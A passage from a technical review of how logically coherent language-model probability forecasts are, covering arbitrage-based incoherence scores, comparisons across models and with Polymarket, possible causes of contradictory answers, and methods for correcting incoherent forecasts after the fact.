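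The sample is also small. Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, including Llama 3.1 8B without reasoning, to avoid favoring their own hypothesis. That is reasonable, but it leaves at most fourteen forecasters. If those were fourteen independent draws, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.13 to 0.87 for the correlation of 0.62, and about −0.05 to 0.81 for the correlation of 0.49. The uncertainty is larger than that because several forecasters share a model and differ only in their prompts.

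Accuracy was a noisy measure of a model's strength. Paleka and colleagues point out that a strong model can have a worse Brier score than a weak one just because its training data end earlier.

They also compared these scores with results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects unrelated to forecasting. The forecasters' error rates on its college-level questions correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The log-market score correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49, but with fourteen forecasters these margins mean little. The frequentist score had the strongest correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66, perhaps because it gives less weight to a few extreme answers.

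Consistency predicted forecasting accuracy at least as well as an exam on college subjects did. Because the exam also predicted accuracy well, much of the correlation between consistency and accuracy may come from general ability. Paleka and colleagues concede that better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting.

### Fifteen newer models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar repeated the comparison in September 2026 with fifteen newer models, using their panel of fourteen questions about a stock's next-day return. The models included three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, five of Anthropic's Claude models (including Opus 5), Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and open-weight models from OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral.

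| | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per unit staked | 0.0021 (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.1994 (Mistral Small 3.2) |
| Brier score | 0.1966 | 0.2157 |

On average, at least one of Mistral's fourteen probabilities for a stock would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make its answers coherent. For GPT-OSS-120B, the average is 0.2 percentage points. A bettor could still make a guaranteed profit of at least 0.001 per unit staked against GPT-OSS-120B on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six, far more than rounding could explain.

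The profit a bettor could make varies by a factor of almost 100 across the models, but their Brier scores vary by only about 10%. Andrews and Sarkar could tell 101 of the 105 pairs of models apart by profit, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero, but only 32 by Brier score. The two measures still rank the models in mostly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean the same order).

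That is higher than the overall correlations from 2024, but the rankings are likely to agree on questions about stock returns. Tomorrow's return is very hard to predict, so a good forecaster can do little more than state how often each range usually occurs. If the normalised returns followed a bell curve exactly, a forecaster who gave the four ranges 16%, 34%, 34% and 16% every day would score about 0.205 on average across the fourteen questions. All fifteen models scored within about 0.01 of this.

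When a model's forecasts depart from the usual frequencies, they reflect either information about the next day, which is rare, or error. Errors that vary from one session to the next produce incoherence and also worsen the Brier score. On the fourteen questions, forecasts with a mean profit of 0.2 have a Brier score at least 0.003 worse than the nearest coherent forecasts, whatever the stocks do. The best and worst Brier scores differ by only 0.019. In a subject where some forecasters know much more than others, knowledge would affect the Brier score more, and the rankings by profit and by Brier score could agree less.

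Memory could also make the two rankings more alike, since a model that remembers the outcomes does well on both scores. Andrews and Sarkar chose dates after GPT-OSS-120B's release, but they warn that the training data of several other models may have included information about the returns. Because such leakage is widespread, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, urge caution about any claim that language models match human forecasters.

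The comparison has other limits:

- It covers one subject, and models might rank differently on elections or epidemics.
- Every model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which are much newer, and part of its lead may come from how much each model reasoned before answering.
- The other fourteen models answered each question only once, so their averages are noisier than GPT-OSS-120B's.
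- The prompt was the same for all models, but changing it might change the order, since other models may be more or less sensitive than GPT-OSS-120B to details such as irrelevant notes.

### Questions that link stocks or days

The score of 0.0021 is for questions about one stock on one day. Andrews and Sarkar then showed GPT-OSS-120B the recent returns of two stocks at once. The extra data alone made the model less coherent on the questions about a single stock. Adding sixteen joint questions, such as whether both stocks will fall sharply, raised the profit by 0.0024 over that from the two stocks' separate questions. This increase is larger than the model's score on the original panel.

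Questions that linked several days also raised the profit at every horizon from two to four days. Comparisons between horizons are less reliable because the opening of the prompt mentions how many days ahead the questions go, which affects the answers. For example, the model was more coherent about the next day when the prompt asked it to consider three days rather than two.

Adding questions cannot lower the score, so some of these increases might come from the number of questions alone. The comparison of "linked" and "dispersed" sets avoids this, because both kinds have eight questions and a linked set has only one more equality. Andrews and Sarkar made the comparison for pairs of days as well as pairs of stocks.

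In the two-day version, a linked set might ask for the probability of a sharp fall on day one followed by another on day two, and the probability of a sharp fall on day one followed by anything else. These two answers must add up to the probability of a sharp fall on day one. The linked sets allowed a higher profit, by an average of 0.0021 for two days and 0.0010 for two stocks, and both confidence intervals were well above zero.

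In the two-day case, one extra equation relating eight answers therefore added as much profit as the bettor could make from the whole fourteen-question panel. A benchmark that mostly asks about each event and its negation will miss much of this incoherence. The linked experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, so they can't show whether the less coherent models would get worse by a similar amount.

### A model with web search on everyday questions

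In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that searches the web before it answers. The questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and on public data series such as economic statistics and share prices. The test set had 243 market questions and 1,344 data questions from May to July 2026. For each question, another model wrote a negation and a series of progressively broader events. For some, it also wrote a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen.

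The system's Brier score was 0.152. Its probabilities for an event and its negation had a root-mean-square error of 22 percentage points from a total of 100%. For the sets of alternatives, the error was 47 points. This measure gives large errors extra weight, so the typical error may have been smaller.

These figures convert roughly to the older scale. The log-market score of a negation pair is at least the squared difference between 1 and the sum of its two probabilities, so the average here was at least 0.047, almost five times the threshold for a failed check. This lower bound doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 was better or worse than o1-mini, which averaged 0.07 to 0.08 on different questions.

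Faulty questions can't explain most of the errors. Yuan and colleagues read 150 of the question groups by hand, 50 of each kind, and found no mistakes in the logic, which puts the share of faulty groups below about 6% for each kind with 95% confidence. Even if 6% of the sets of alternatives were faulty, and the probabilities in each faulty set added up to a total 100 points away from 100%, those sets would contribute only 0.06 to an average squared error of 0.22.

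The system was not always more coherent on the types of question where it was more accurate. It was more accurate on market questions (Brier score 0.145) than on data questions (0.158). But it was less coherent on market questions when measured by squared negation error, which was almost five times as large there, and less coherent on data questions when measured by squared error on sets of alternatives, which was nearly three times as large there.

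*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tests models on prediction-market questions, concludes that most models handle mutually exclusive and nested markets correctly, an ability it calls "already reliable and largely mature". This is compatible with findings of incoherence, because a model can understand that only one candidate can win and still give three candidates a total of 130% when asked about each in a separate conversation. GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it saw its whole panel of questions together and much less so when it didn't.

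### How coherent are prediction markets?

Prediction markets allow a comparison with human forecasts, because their prices are often read as probabilities and real bettors profit when those prices contradict each other. Polymarket, one of the largest, lists a yes-or-no ticket for each possible winner of an election or tournament. Each "yes" ticket pays $1 if that contender wins, so the prices of all the "yes" tickets should total $1.

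Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, studied markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. In 662 of the 1,578 markets with several outcomes, the outcomes' prices at some point added up to at least a few cents more or less than $1. A "yes" ticket and a "no" ticket on a single question should also cost $1 together, but the study found gaps in 7,051 of about 17,200 questions. The researchers estimate that traders made almost $40 million from these contradictions.

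The true figure is probably much lower. Saguillo and colleagues reconstructed prices from completed trades and carried old prices forward for up to two and a half hours, so two prices in their data may never have been available at the same moment. They also counted trades by one account within about an hour as a single bet. In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) required evidence that a trader had completed a winning set of tickets within minutes or converted it into cash, and they found $291,424 for the same twelve months.

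Gebele and colleagues excluded gaps within a single question. In a week of Polymarket's order data from May 2026, they found that the offers for "yes" and "no" mirrored each other exactly, except for 20 isolated glitches in the data feed. Old prices therefore probably caused many of the gaps in the earlier study.

The remaining contradictions depended on how quickly a bettor could cash in. Polymarket lets traders exchange a set of "no" tickets for cash and other tickets before the event is decided, but it doesn't offer this for "yes" tickets. A sure profit of a cent or two is worth little to someone who must lock up money for months to collect it. In order data from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes in which the "yes" side offered a sure profit after fees and only 36 on the "no" side. Many episodes ended within seconds, but in the timing analysis 366 of 624 lasted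 at least 50 minutes.

GPT-5.1 with web search was far less coherent than the market. The market studies count a gap of a few cents as a contradiction, while the model's totals for similar sets of outcomes were off by a root mean square of 47 points. GPT-OSS-120B compares better with the market on its stock questions. A market whose four outcomes were priced at a total of 95 cents would score 0.0125 per unit staked, about six times the model's average.

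This is an imperfect comparison of models with people, because a market price combines many people's opinions after traders have removed the most profitable contradictions, and because traders see all the outcomes of one election on the same page. The closest parallel to asking a model in separate sessions is a pair of logically connected markets that Polymarket lists separately, such as who wins a state and by what margin. Among 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 American elections, Saguillo and colleagues confirmed 13 connected pairs that fitted their definition, and traders made roughly $95,000 from them. That is too few pairs to say whether people are more coherent than models across separate questions.

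### Why the correlation doesn't show that coherence improves accuracy

Across models, more coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate, but making a particular model more coherent wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate. A stronger model probably reads the conditions of a question more carefully, knows more about how often similar events happen, and makes fewer arithmetic errors. Each of these improves both coherence and accuracy, so the two would be correlated even if coherence contributed nothing to accuracy.

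Scores on the MMLU exam also predict forecasting accuracy, but we wouldn't expect a model to forecast elections better after memorising the exam's answers. GPT-OSS-120B's lead over much newer models suggests that coherence depends on more than general ability, but it doesn't show that coherence makes a model accurate.

Moving a model's forecasts towards 50% can make them more coherent but less accurate. Suppose a model gives an event 90% and its negation 20%, and events like this happen 85% of the time. Its expected Brier score, averaged over the two questions, is 0.13. If every answer moves halfway towards 50%, the model gives 70% and 35%. The two probabilities then sum to 105% instead of 110%, which halves the bettor's profit per unit staked, but the shift discards some of the information in the forecasts and the expected Brier score worsens to 0.159.

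Replacing incoherent forecasts with the *nearest* coherent ones always improves the Brier score of the whole set, because of the geometry of de Finetti's theorem. The replacement causes the improvement, but it can be small, and other changes that lower the bettor's profit may not improve the score. The forecast for the one question a user asked may also get worse, because the guarantee covers only the set as a whole.

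Comparisons within a single model are better evidence of whether the score tracks accuracy than comparisons across models, but their results are mixed. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent, accuracy didn't reliably improve. Yuan and colleagues used two methods to remove every measured contradiction from GPT-5.1's forecasts. One improved the Brier score by 2.8% and the other worsened it by 4.0%.

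Calibration can also improve without coherence improving, as Matta and colleagues found when common methods for improving a model's calibration left its logical violations unchanged. A model can also become more coherent on one check and less coherent on another. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, training a small model further for forecasting cut its average log-market score on paraphrases from 0.030 to 0.020, but raised it on negations from 0.043 to 0.063.

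Within one model, incoherence can still help identify weak answers. On the trivia questions of Wang and Stengel-Eskin, answers tended to be wrong more often when total confidence was higher. A user could treat a total far above 100% as a warning, but correcting the total wouldn't supply the missing fact.

Someone choosing among finished models can use coherence to pick a forecaster for questions about 2035 if coherent models are usually more accurate on the subject she cares about, even if she doesn't know why. A developer deciding whether to train a model for coherence needs to know what causes the correlation, and comparing fifteen different models can't establish that.

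## What violations show about the model

A positive score proves that no single probability distribution could have produced the model's answers, but it doesn't show why. Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not match its "true" beliefs. Several explanations are possible, and a researcher can help distinguish them by repeating, rewording or regrouping the questions and comparing the results. More than one can be true of the same model.

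### Random variation between answers

A sure profit can't be negative, so random errors don't cancel out in an average score. Suppose a model's underlying probabilities for rain and no rain are 60% and 40%, and each answer has an independent random error with a standard deviation of five points. The errors average zero, but the total misses 100% by about 5.6 points on average, which gives a bettor 0.028 per unit staked. If random error is the whole explanation, the total will be too high about as often as too low, and the profit will shrink as the researcher averages more answers to each question before calculating it.

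Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested this on seven current models. Each question came with records, such as the past accuracy of news sources that disagreed about whether a textile plant would close. In separate sessions, Potash asked for the probability that the plant would close, the probability that one source was careful, and the probability of closure if that source was careful and if it was careless. In one example, the source has a 25.8% chance of being careful, and the chance of closure is 11.4% if it is and 37.4% if it isn't, so the expected-evidence condition requires an overall chance of 30.7%.

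Potash measured the gap between each model's direct answer and the answer implied by the other probabilities, in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. For some items, Potash asked every question in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap would remain after averaging out the variation between the wordings.

| Model | Average gap | Variation between wordings | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
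|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

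The persistent gap is a root mean square, so a few large errors can push it above the average gap. This happened with DeepSeek, which was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few.

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but noise seems to account for most of GLM's and less than half of Gemini's. The two intervals overlap, so this difference is only suggestive. Four of the seven models have a persistent gap whose interval excludes zero, so random variation can't fully explain their gaps. It explains even less for GPT-OSS-120B, which usually repeated its contradictory answers exactly.

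### The human pattern

People also contradict themselves in ways that don't average out. Zhu and Griffiths looked for the same pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two LLaMA-2 models in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024). They asked the models for probabilities involving 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025, and combined the answers into sums that would equal zero if the answers were coherent.

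The AND-OR condition gives the sum $p(A) + p(B) - p(A \text{ and } B) - p(A \text{ or } B)$, which adds two terms and subtracts two. People's average for this sum is close to zero. The BUT condition gives $p(A) + p(B \text{ and not } A) - p(A \text{ or } B)$, which adds one more term than it subtracts, and people's average is positive. When a sum adds two more terms than it subtracts, their average is about twice as large. All four models showed the same relationship.

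One explanation for the human results is the Bayesian Sampler, a theory in which a person imagines a few cases, counts those in which the event happens, and hedges towards 50% because the sample is small. If the event happens in $x$ of $N$ imagined cases, she reports

$$\frac{x+\beta}{N+2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the hedge. Take $N = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, and suppose that A has a probability of 60%, B without A 10%, and at least one of them 70%. Her reports average 58.3%, 16.7% and 66.7%. The first two total 75%, which is 8.3 points more than the third. For an event and its negation the hedges cancel, so the reports still average 100% in total. Her underlying probabilities are coherent throughout, and only her reports contradict each other.

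Zhu and Griffiths suggest that training a model to predict the next word produces something similar, because such training can amount to Bayesian inference about a hidden probability. Their argument relies on de Finetti's theorem on exchangeable sequences, and they acknowledge that individual tokens may not be exchangeable.

The data fit this account, but Zhu and Griffiths concede that the models' answers don't clearly distinguish it from a rival theory in which people misread some of the imagined cases. They also point out that a forecaster who always answered 50% would show the same pattern. They found that the models' repeated answers, like people's, varied most when they averaged near 50%. Some of this is unavoidable, because answers can't go below 0% and so can't vary much if they average 2%.

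Newer models' errors look less like people's. People often commit the conjunction fallacy, rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did this on the English questions, and the two other models did it 5% and 10% of the time. Potash found that Claude Haiku's direct answers tended to be slightly higher than the probabilities implied by its other answers, while Gemini's tended to be slightly lower. A shared human-like bias would push both models the same way.

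### Related questions that the model never works out together

A model that answers each question in a separate session can't compare its answers, so a violation may reflect that limit and need not mean that the model's beliefs are confused. The main evidence is that GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost vanished when it saw all fourteen stock questions at once. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, found a similar effect in Google's small Gemma-2-9b model. Asking about an event and its complement in one prompt, and letting the model reason first, made its answers significantly more coherent and more accurate.

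A joint query, which asks for the probabilities of an event and its complement in one session, changes several things at once. The session has only one style of prompt and one reading of the question, so it removes contradictions that come from differences between sessions. The model can also get its second answer by subtracting the first from 100%, however inaccurate the first was.

Separate sessions can't fully explain the incoherence. A calculator stays consistent even if someone switches it off between sums, and so would a forecaster who consulted the same list of imagined futures every time. Potash's results suggest that judgment makes the separate computations come out differently. No model's average gap was above 0.055 when the records gave every number and the puzzle was simple, but the gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku when the records used words such as "usually"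 and the claim joined several linked facts.

The two most coherent models in the table reasoned the least, which suggests that too little reasoning isn't the cause of the incoherence. That comparison is weak because the models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. In all seven models, wordings that led to longer reasoning produced forecasts that were neither more nor less coherent. This is good evidence that thinking longer about one question doesn't solve the problem. It is weaker evidence about reasoning across questions, because a model can think at length about the plant and still estimate the source's reliability differently in another session.

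The bounded-reasoner view also suggests that a model's simpler answers should be better than its direct answers to combined questions. If a model judged the parts well and failed only to combine them, combining them for it could improve on its direct answer. In Potash's experiment, the combined answer was closer to the truth than the direct one only 39–49% of the time, depending on the model. Among the items with the largest gaps, it was closer 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Claude Haiku. A rule for choosing between the two answers that improves one model's forecasts can therefore make another's worse.

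### Different speakers in different contexts

The people who wrote a model's training text disagree, so a model that learned to continue all of their texts may have no single opinion and may answer as whichever kind of writer the prompt suggests. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Marks and colleagues formalised this idea as the "Persona Selection Model", in which a language model constantly searches for the persona that best fits its context.

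Dragonevskiy's theorem about two authors is the best argument for this view, because it shows that even a perfect next-word predictor can contradict itself. Suppose one author writes 100 texts that all assert a claim, and another writes 100 texts that all deny it. If the style correlation is 0.3, the first author writes 65 texts in style one and 35 in style two, and the second does the reverse.

| | Texts that assert the claim | Texts that deny it | Ideal predictor's probability for the claim |
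|---|---|---|---|
| Style one | 65 | 35 | 0.65 |
| Style two | 35 | 65 | 0.35 |

A bettor who sells one ticket at 0.65 and buys one at 0.35 makes a sure profit of 0.30, as the theorem states. But Dragonevskiy's own definition of the score, like Andrews and Sarkar's, limits the total stake to one ticket, so the bettor can trade only half a ticket in each style. This halves the profit to 0.15 per unit staked, the form his experiments use.

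The predictor is coherent within each style. In style one, for example, it gives the claim 65% and its negation 35%. Next-word training never compares the two styles, so more text or a larger model would only reproduce the split more exactly. It is unclear how much this matters for a real chatbot, because writers agree about many claims and the theorem doesn't cover the further training that developers give chatbots after they have learned to predict text.

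Dragonevskiy accepts the objection that style is real evidence about the author and that the predictor has therefore made no mistake. He replies that the "defect" is a mismatch between training, which rewards imitation, and use, which calls for an answer about the claim itself, regardless of the asker's style. The reply works for an experiment in which the researcher assigns the styles, but it is weaker for ordinary conversations, where a specialist's vocabulary may hint at what the asker already knows. In both cases, this kind of violation is a sign of successful imitation rather than a failure of logic.

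If the theorem describes real models, they should be coherent within one format but contradict themselves between formats. Dragonevskiy's first experiment tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on fictional objects, capital cities, and comparisons such as which of two mountains is higher. The table gives the sure profit per unit staked. Its last two columns compare Russian yes-or-no questions with English true-or-false ones.

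| Model | Within one format, all patterns (median) | Negation pairs, Russian / English (median) | Between formats (mean) | Claims with a profit above 0.25 between formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.024 | 0.472 / 0.165 | 0.151 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.177 / 0.001 | 0.021 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.038 / 0.105 | 0.064 | 13% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.052 / 0.117 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

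Judging by the all-patterns medians, the forecasts appear nearly coherent within a format. Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to close the project if all four medians were below 0.05, and they were. He then examined the cross-format profits, an analysis he labels post hoc.

These results fit the theorem less well than they seem to. A minority of large violations can raise a mean while barely affecting a median, so the medians within one format aren't comparable with the means between formats. The all-patterns medians also pool negation pairs with easier patterns that a model can pass by being confident about everything. On negation pairs in Russian, the smallest model's median was 0.472, close to the maximum of 0.5, so it gave a claim and its negation nearly the same extreme answer, such as 97% for both. The two-author theorem doesn't explain contradictions within a single format, which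 Dragonevskiy attributes to other causes. The work is also a single-author preprint on small models, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

A bettor's median sure profit against the 7-billion-parameter model was zero on capital cities and on questions about who is older, but 0.43 on mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths. Dragonevskiy thinks the model's answers are unstable when it is uncertain about the facts. This fits the idea that the model imitates many speakers, since sources disagree more about obscure facts, but the model may equally well lack the information.

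More capable models seem to answer different prompts more consistently, as if from a single belief about each case. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three subjects: patients who might need a kidney test, games of Werewolf (in which players must work out who has a secret role), and social science experiments with unknown results. Some prompts asked for probabilities and others for decisions or bets. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single hidden number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80–95% of the time and explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Adding a second hidden number per case did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable.

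A model can pass this test and still be incoherent. Suppose its internal probability of rain is 60%, but it always adds ten points when asked for the probability that the day will stay dry. Its answers are then 60% for rain and 50% for dry. One hidden number predicts both answers perfectly, but they add up to 110%, so a bettor can make a sure profit. The test also was not designed to provoke changes of speaker, because the prompts varied the decision and not the apparent author.

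A model's beliefs can also change within a session. Smolin and Wilder let a model start reasoning, split the session into several copies, and compared the copies' beliefs. Beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so a model can hold different beliefs in two sessions by the time it answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Changing one's mind after a discussion isn't incoherent, but the result shows that what a model believes can depend heavily on the earlier conversation.

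### A poor report of the belief

A model can have consistent beliefs and still state probabilities that don't match them. If that explains the violations, other ways of measuring its beliefs should give more coherent results than its stated probabilities do.

Small models provide the best evidence that a model's stated confidence can leave out information the model has. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations can distinguish right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.6 to 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing. The preprint calls this a "readout failure" because the information doesn't reach the stated number.

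Zhu and colleagues tried to recover coherent probabilities from Gemma's internal representations of dice questions. On 480 new questions, the model's stated probabilities for an event and its complement missed a total of 100% by 14 points on average, while the recovered ones missed by 4. The smaller miss is weak evidence of a hidden coherent belief, because the method builds in coherence. It trains a network to represent each question partly by one number, and to turn the question into its complement by reversing that number's sign. The recovered probabilities were also no more accurate than the stated ones, with a mean squared error of 0.101 against 0.093. Dividing each stated answer by the total for its pair reduced the average miss to 0.2 points.

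Poor reporting explains less of the incoherence in stronger models. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the hidden number, especially in capable models. In some weaker models, answers to different kinds of question seemed to reflect the same belief on mismatched scales. Such a model might give an event a 60% probability but reject a 2-to-1 bet on it, which is worth taking at any probability above a third. But even in the best models, the hidden number left 10–40% of the variation unexplained, which is more than enough to allow sure profits of a few hundredths.

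Matta and colleagues propose a rule for deciding whether violations come from a model's beliefs or from its reports. If a method of measuring confidence gives the same result for every rewording but still breaks the laws of probability, they attribute the violations to the beliefs. The rule is sensible, but their own evidence doesn't satisfy it. Sample-based confidence violated the entailment condition on 31% of questions, but it also changed by an average of 16 points when they reworded the prompt. By their rule, those violations could come from the measurement.

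### A different understanding of the question

A coherent forecaster can appear to contradict herself if she interprets a question differently than the tester intended. The clearest example is the word "if". In elementary logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. Most speakers don't use "if" this way. They would reject "If Lyon is the capital of France, then Lyon is in Spain", although it is true in elementary logic because Lyon isn't the capital.

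In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false or B is true. Suppose a forecaster gives 0% both to "Lyon is the capital of France" and to a conditional that begins "if Lyon is the capital of France". Under the logical reading, one of them must be true, so a bettor can get half a ticket on each for nothing and receive at least 0.5. Dragonevskiy tested groups made up of A, "if A then B", and B, and the median profits for his four models were 0.345, 0.500, 0.495 and 0.439. The maximum for such a group is 0.5, and a model reaches it only by giving 0% to a conditional that is true under the logical reading. Scores near 0.5 would therefore be expected from models that use "if" as people do. Dragonevskiy anticipated this problem and excluded these groups from his main measure.

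Potash found another clear misreading. The records covered 300 batteries from two production lines, and the question was how likely a battery chosen at random from the two lines combined would be to keep its capacity if charged slowly. The right answer is 60.5%. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the correct answer to a slightly different question. That figure is exactly the share that kept their capacity among batteries technicians had in fact charged slowly, most of which came from the line whose slowly charged batteries lasted better. DeepSeek's answers about the separate parts of the problem were all correct and implied 60.5%. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging.

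Such misreadings can't explain most of the incoherence, because models also fail checks that use negations or close paraphrases, which leave little room for a second reading. Vague words don't seem to be the main problem either. Six of the seven models had average gaps of only 0.04 to 0.11 on Potash's simplest verbal puzzles, where a model had to turn phrases such as "usually" into numbers.

### Tests that separate the explanations

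Averaging and joint queries are the easiest tests to run. But a joint query would reduce contradictions whether they came from random variation, from working out each answer separately or from a change of speaker, so its result can't show which was the cause. The most informative experiments keep the sessions separate and change only one thing.

| Test | Contradictions should shrink if the cause is | Results so far |
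|---|---|---|
| Repeat each question and average the answers | random variation | Little change for GPT-OSS-120B. In Potash's data, rewording suggests a large effect for GLM 5.3 and a small one for Gemini 3.8 Flash. |
| Ask all the related questions in one session | random variation, separate working or a change of speaker | Contradictions almost vanished for GPT-OSS-120B. |
| Keep sessions separate, but have the model work out the related probabilities before each answer | separate working | A prescribed counting procedure made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. |
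| Use one style and format for every question | a change of speaker | Dragonevskiy's small models still contradicted themselves on negation. |
| Infer the belief from choices and bets | poor reporting | In capable models, choices and stated probabilities mostly reflect the same belief, as Smolin and Wilder found. |
| Spell out the intended reading, for example "given that" in place of "if" | a different understanding | None of the studies described here compared the two wordings. |

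## Correcting inconsistent forecasts after the fact

Users can remove contradictions from a model's answers without knowing what caused them or changing the model's weights. The bettor's best trade against a logarithmic market maker moves the prices to coherent values, which users can adopt as corrected forecasts.

### The nearest coherent forecasts

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain. The coherent forecasts are the pairs that add up to 100%, which form a straight line from (1, 0), where it rains, to (0, 1), where it stays dry. The nearest point on that line is (0.5, 0.5), or 50% for each.

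The shortest step to a line meets it at a right angle. The model's answer, the corrected answer and either end of the line therefore form a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\underbrace{0.4^2 + 0.6^2}_{\text{error before: } 0.52} = \underbrace{0.1^2 + 0.1^2}_{\text{step: } 0.02} + \underbrace{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}_{\text{error after: } 0.50}.$$

The triangle is the same at both ends, so the total squared error falls from 0.52 to 0.50 whether or not it rains.

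Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove the general result, which appeared in a journal in 2009. Let $f$ be the list of forecasts, $g$ the nearest coherent list, and $v$ the list of 1s and 0s for what actually happens. For every possible $v$,

$$\lVert v-g\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert v-f\rVert^2 - \lVert f-g\rVert^2.$$

The total squared error therefore falls by at least the squared distance between the old forecasts and the new ones. Conversely, if a list of forecasts is coherent, no other list does at least as well in every outcome, so any further improvement requires knowledge of the world.

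When the condition is an inequality, the gain can exceed the minimum. In one of Predd and colleagues' examples, a forecaster gives 95% to an event and 55% to another event that includes it. The nearest coherent forecast is 75% for both.

| What happens | Squared error before | Squared error after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Only the broader event | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
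| Neither event | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

The theorem holds for every continuous proper scoring rule if the total score is the sum of the scores on individual questions and "nearest" is measured by the distance associated with the rule. For the logarithmic score, the nearest forecasts are the bettor's final prices in the log-market score. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that similar results hold under much weaker conditions than summing the scores.

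Conditional questions fall outside the theorem because their coherent answers don't form a convex set. For example, 20%, 20% and 4% are coherent answers for rain, a late train given rain, and both together, and so are 80%, 80% and 64%. Averaging the two sets gives 50%, 50% and 34%, which is incoherent because the chance of both should be 50% of 50%, or 25%. The bettor's prices can still help with conditional questions. In the earlier example, they improved the total log score by 0.033 in every outcome.

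### When a correction makes a forecast worse

The guarantee applies to the total squared error over the whole set. If it rains, moving the rain forecast from 60% to 50% raises its squared error from 0.16 to 0.25, but the total still falls because the error on "no rain" drops from 0.36 to 0.25. A user who cares only about the rain forecast should expect the correction to help only if the true chance of rain is below 55%.

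Predd and colleagues' result also allows a different scoring rule for each question, so a user can give the rain question more weight. If rain counts nine times as much as its negation, the best correction is 58% for rain and 42% for no rain. The rain forecast moves less as its weight grows, and it doesn't move at all if only rain counts, because any single probability is coherent by itself.

The guaranteed gain is also often small. For an event and its negation, the gain across both forecasts is half the square of the amount by which their total exceeds 100%, so it is 0.005 for a total of 110% and 0.00005 for a total of 101%. Yuan and colleagues tested a GPT-5.1 system whose totals for such pairs missed 100% by a root mean square of 22 points. Correcting every pair would lower its average squared error by about 0.012 per question, compared with a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions.

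Finally, the guarantee holds only if the questions are logically related in the way the correction assumes. In the earlier example about landing on Mars, the supposed negation had the wrong deadline, so a careful forecaster sensibly answered 15% and 95%. The correction would change these answers to 10% and 90%. If the first landing came during 2030, both questions would resolve yes, and the total squared error would rise from 0.725 to 0.82. The error would fall by 0.005 in every other case, but by the forecaster's own probabilities the correction would raise the error on average.

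### Correcting one question at a time

The theorem starts from a complete set of answers, but most users ask a single question. Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster that generates the rest of the set. For each question, it

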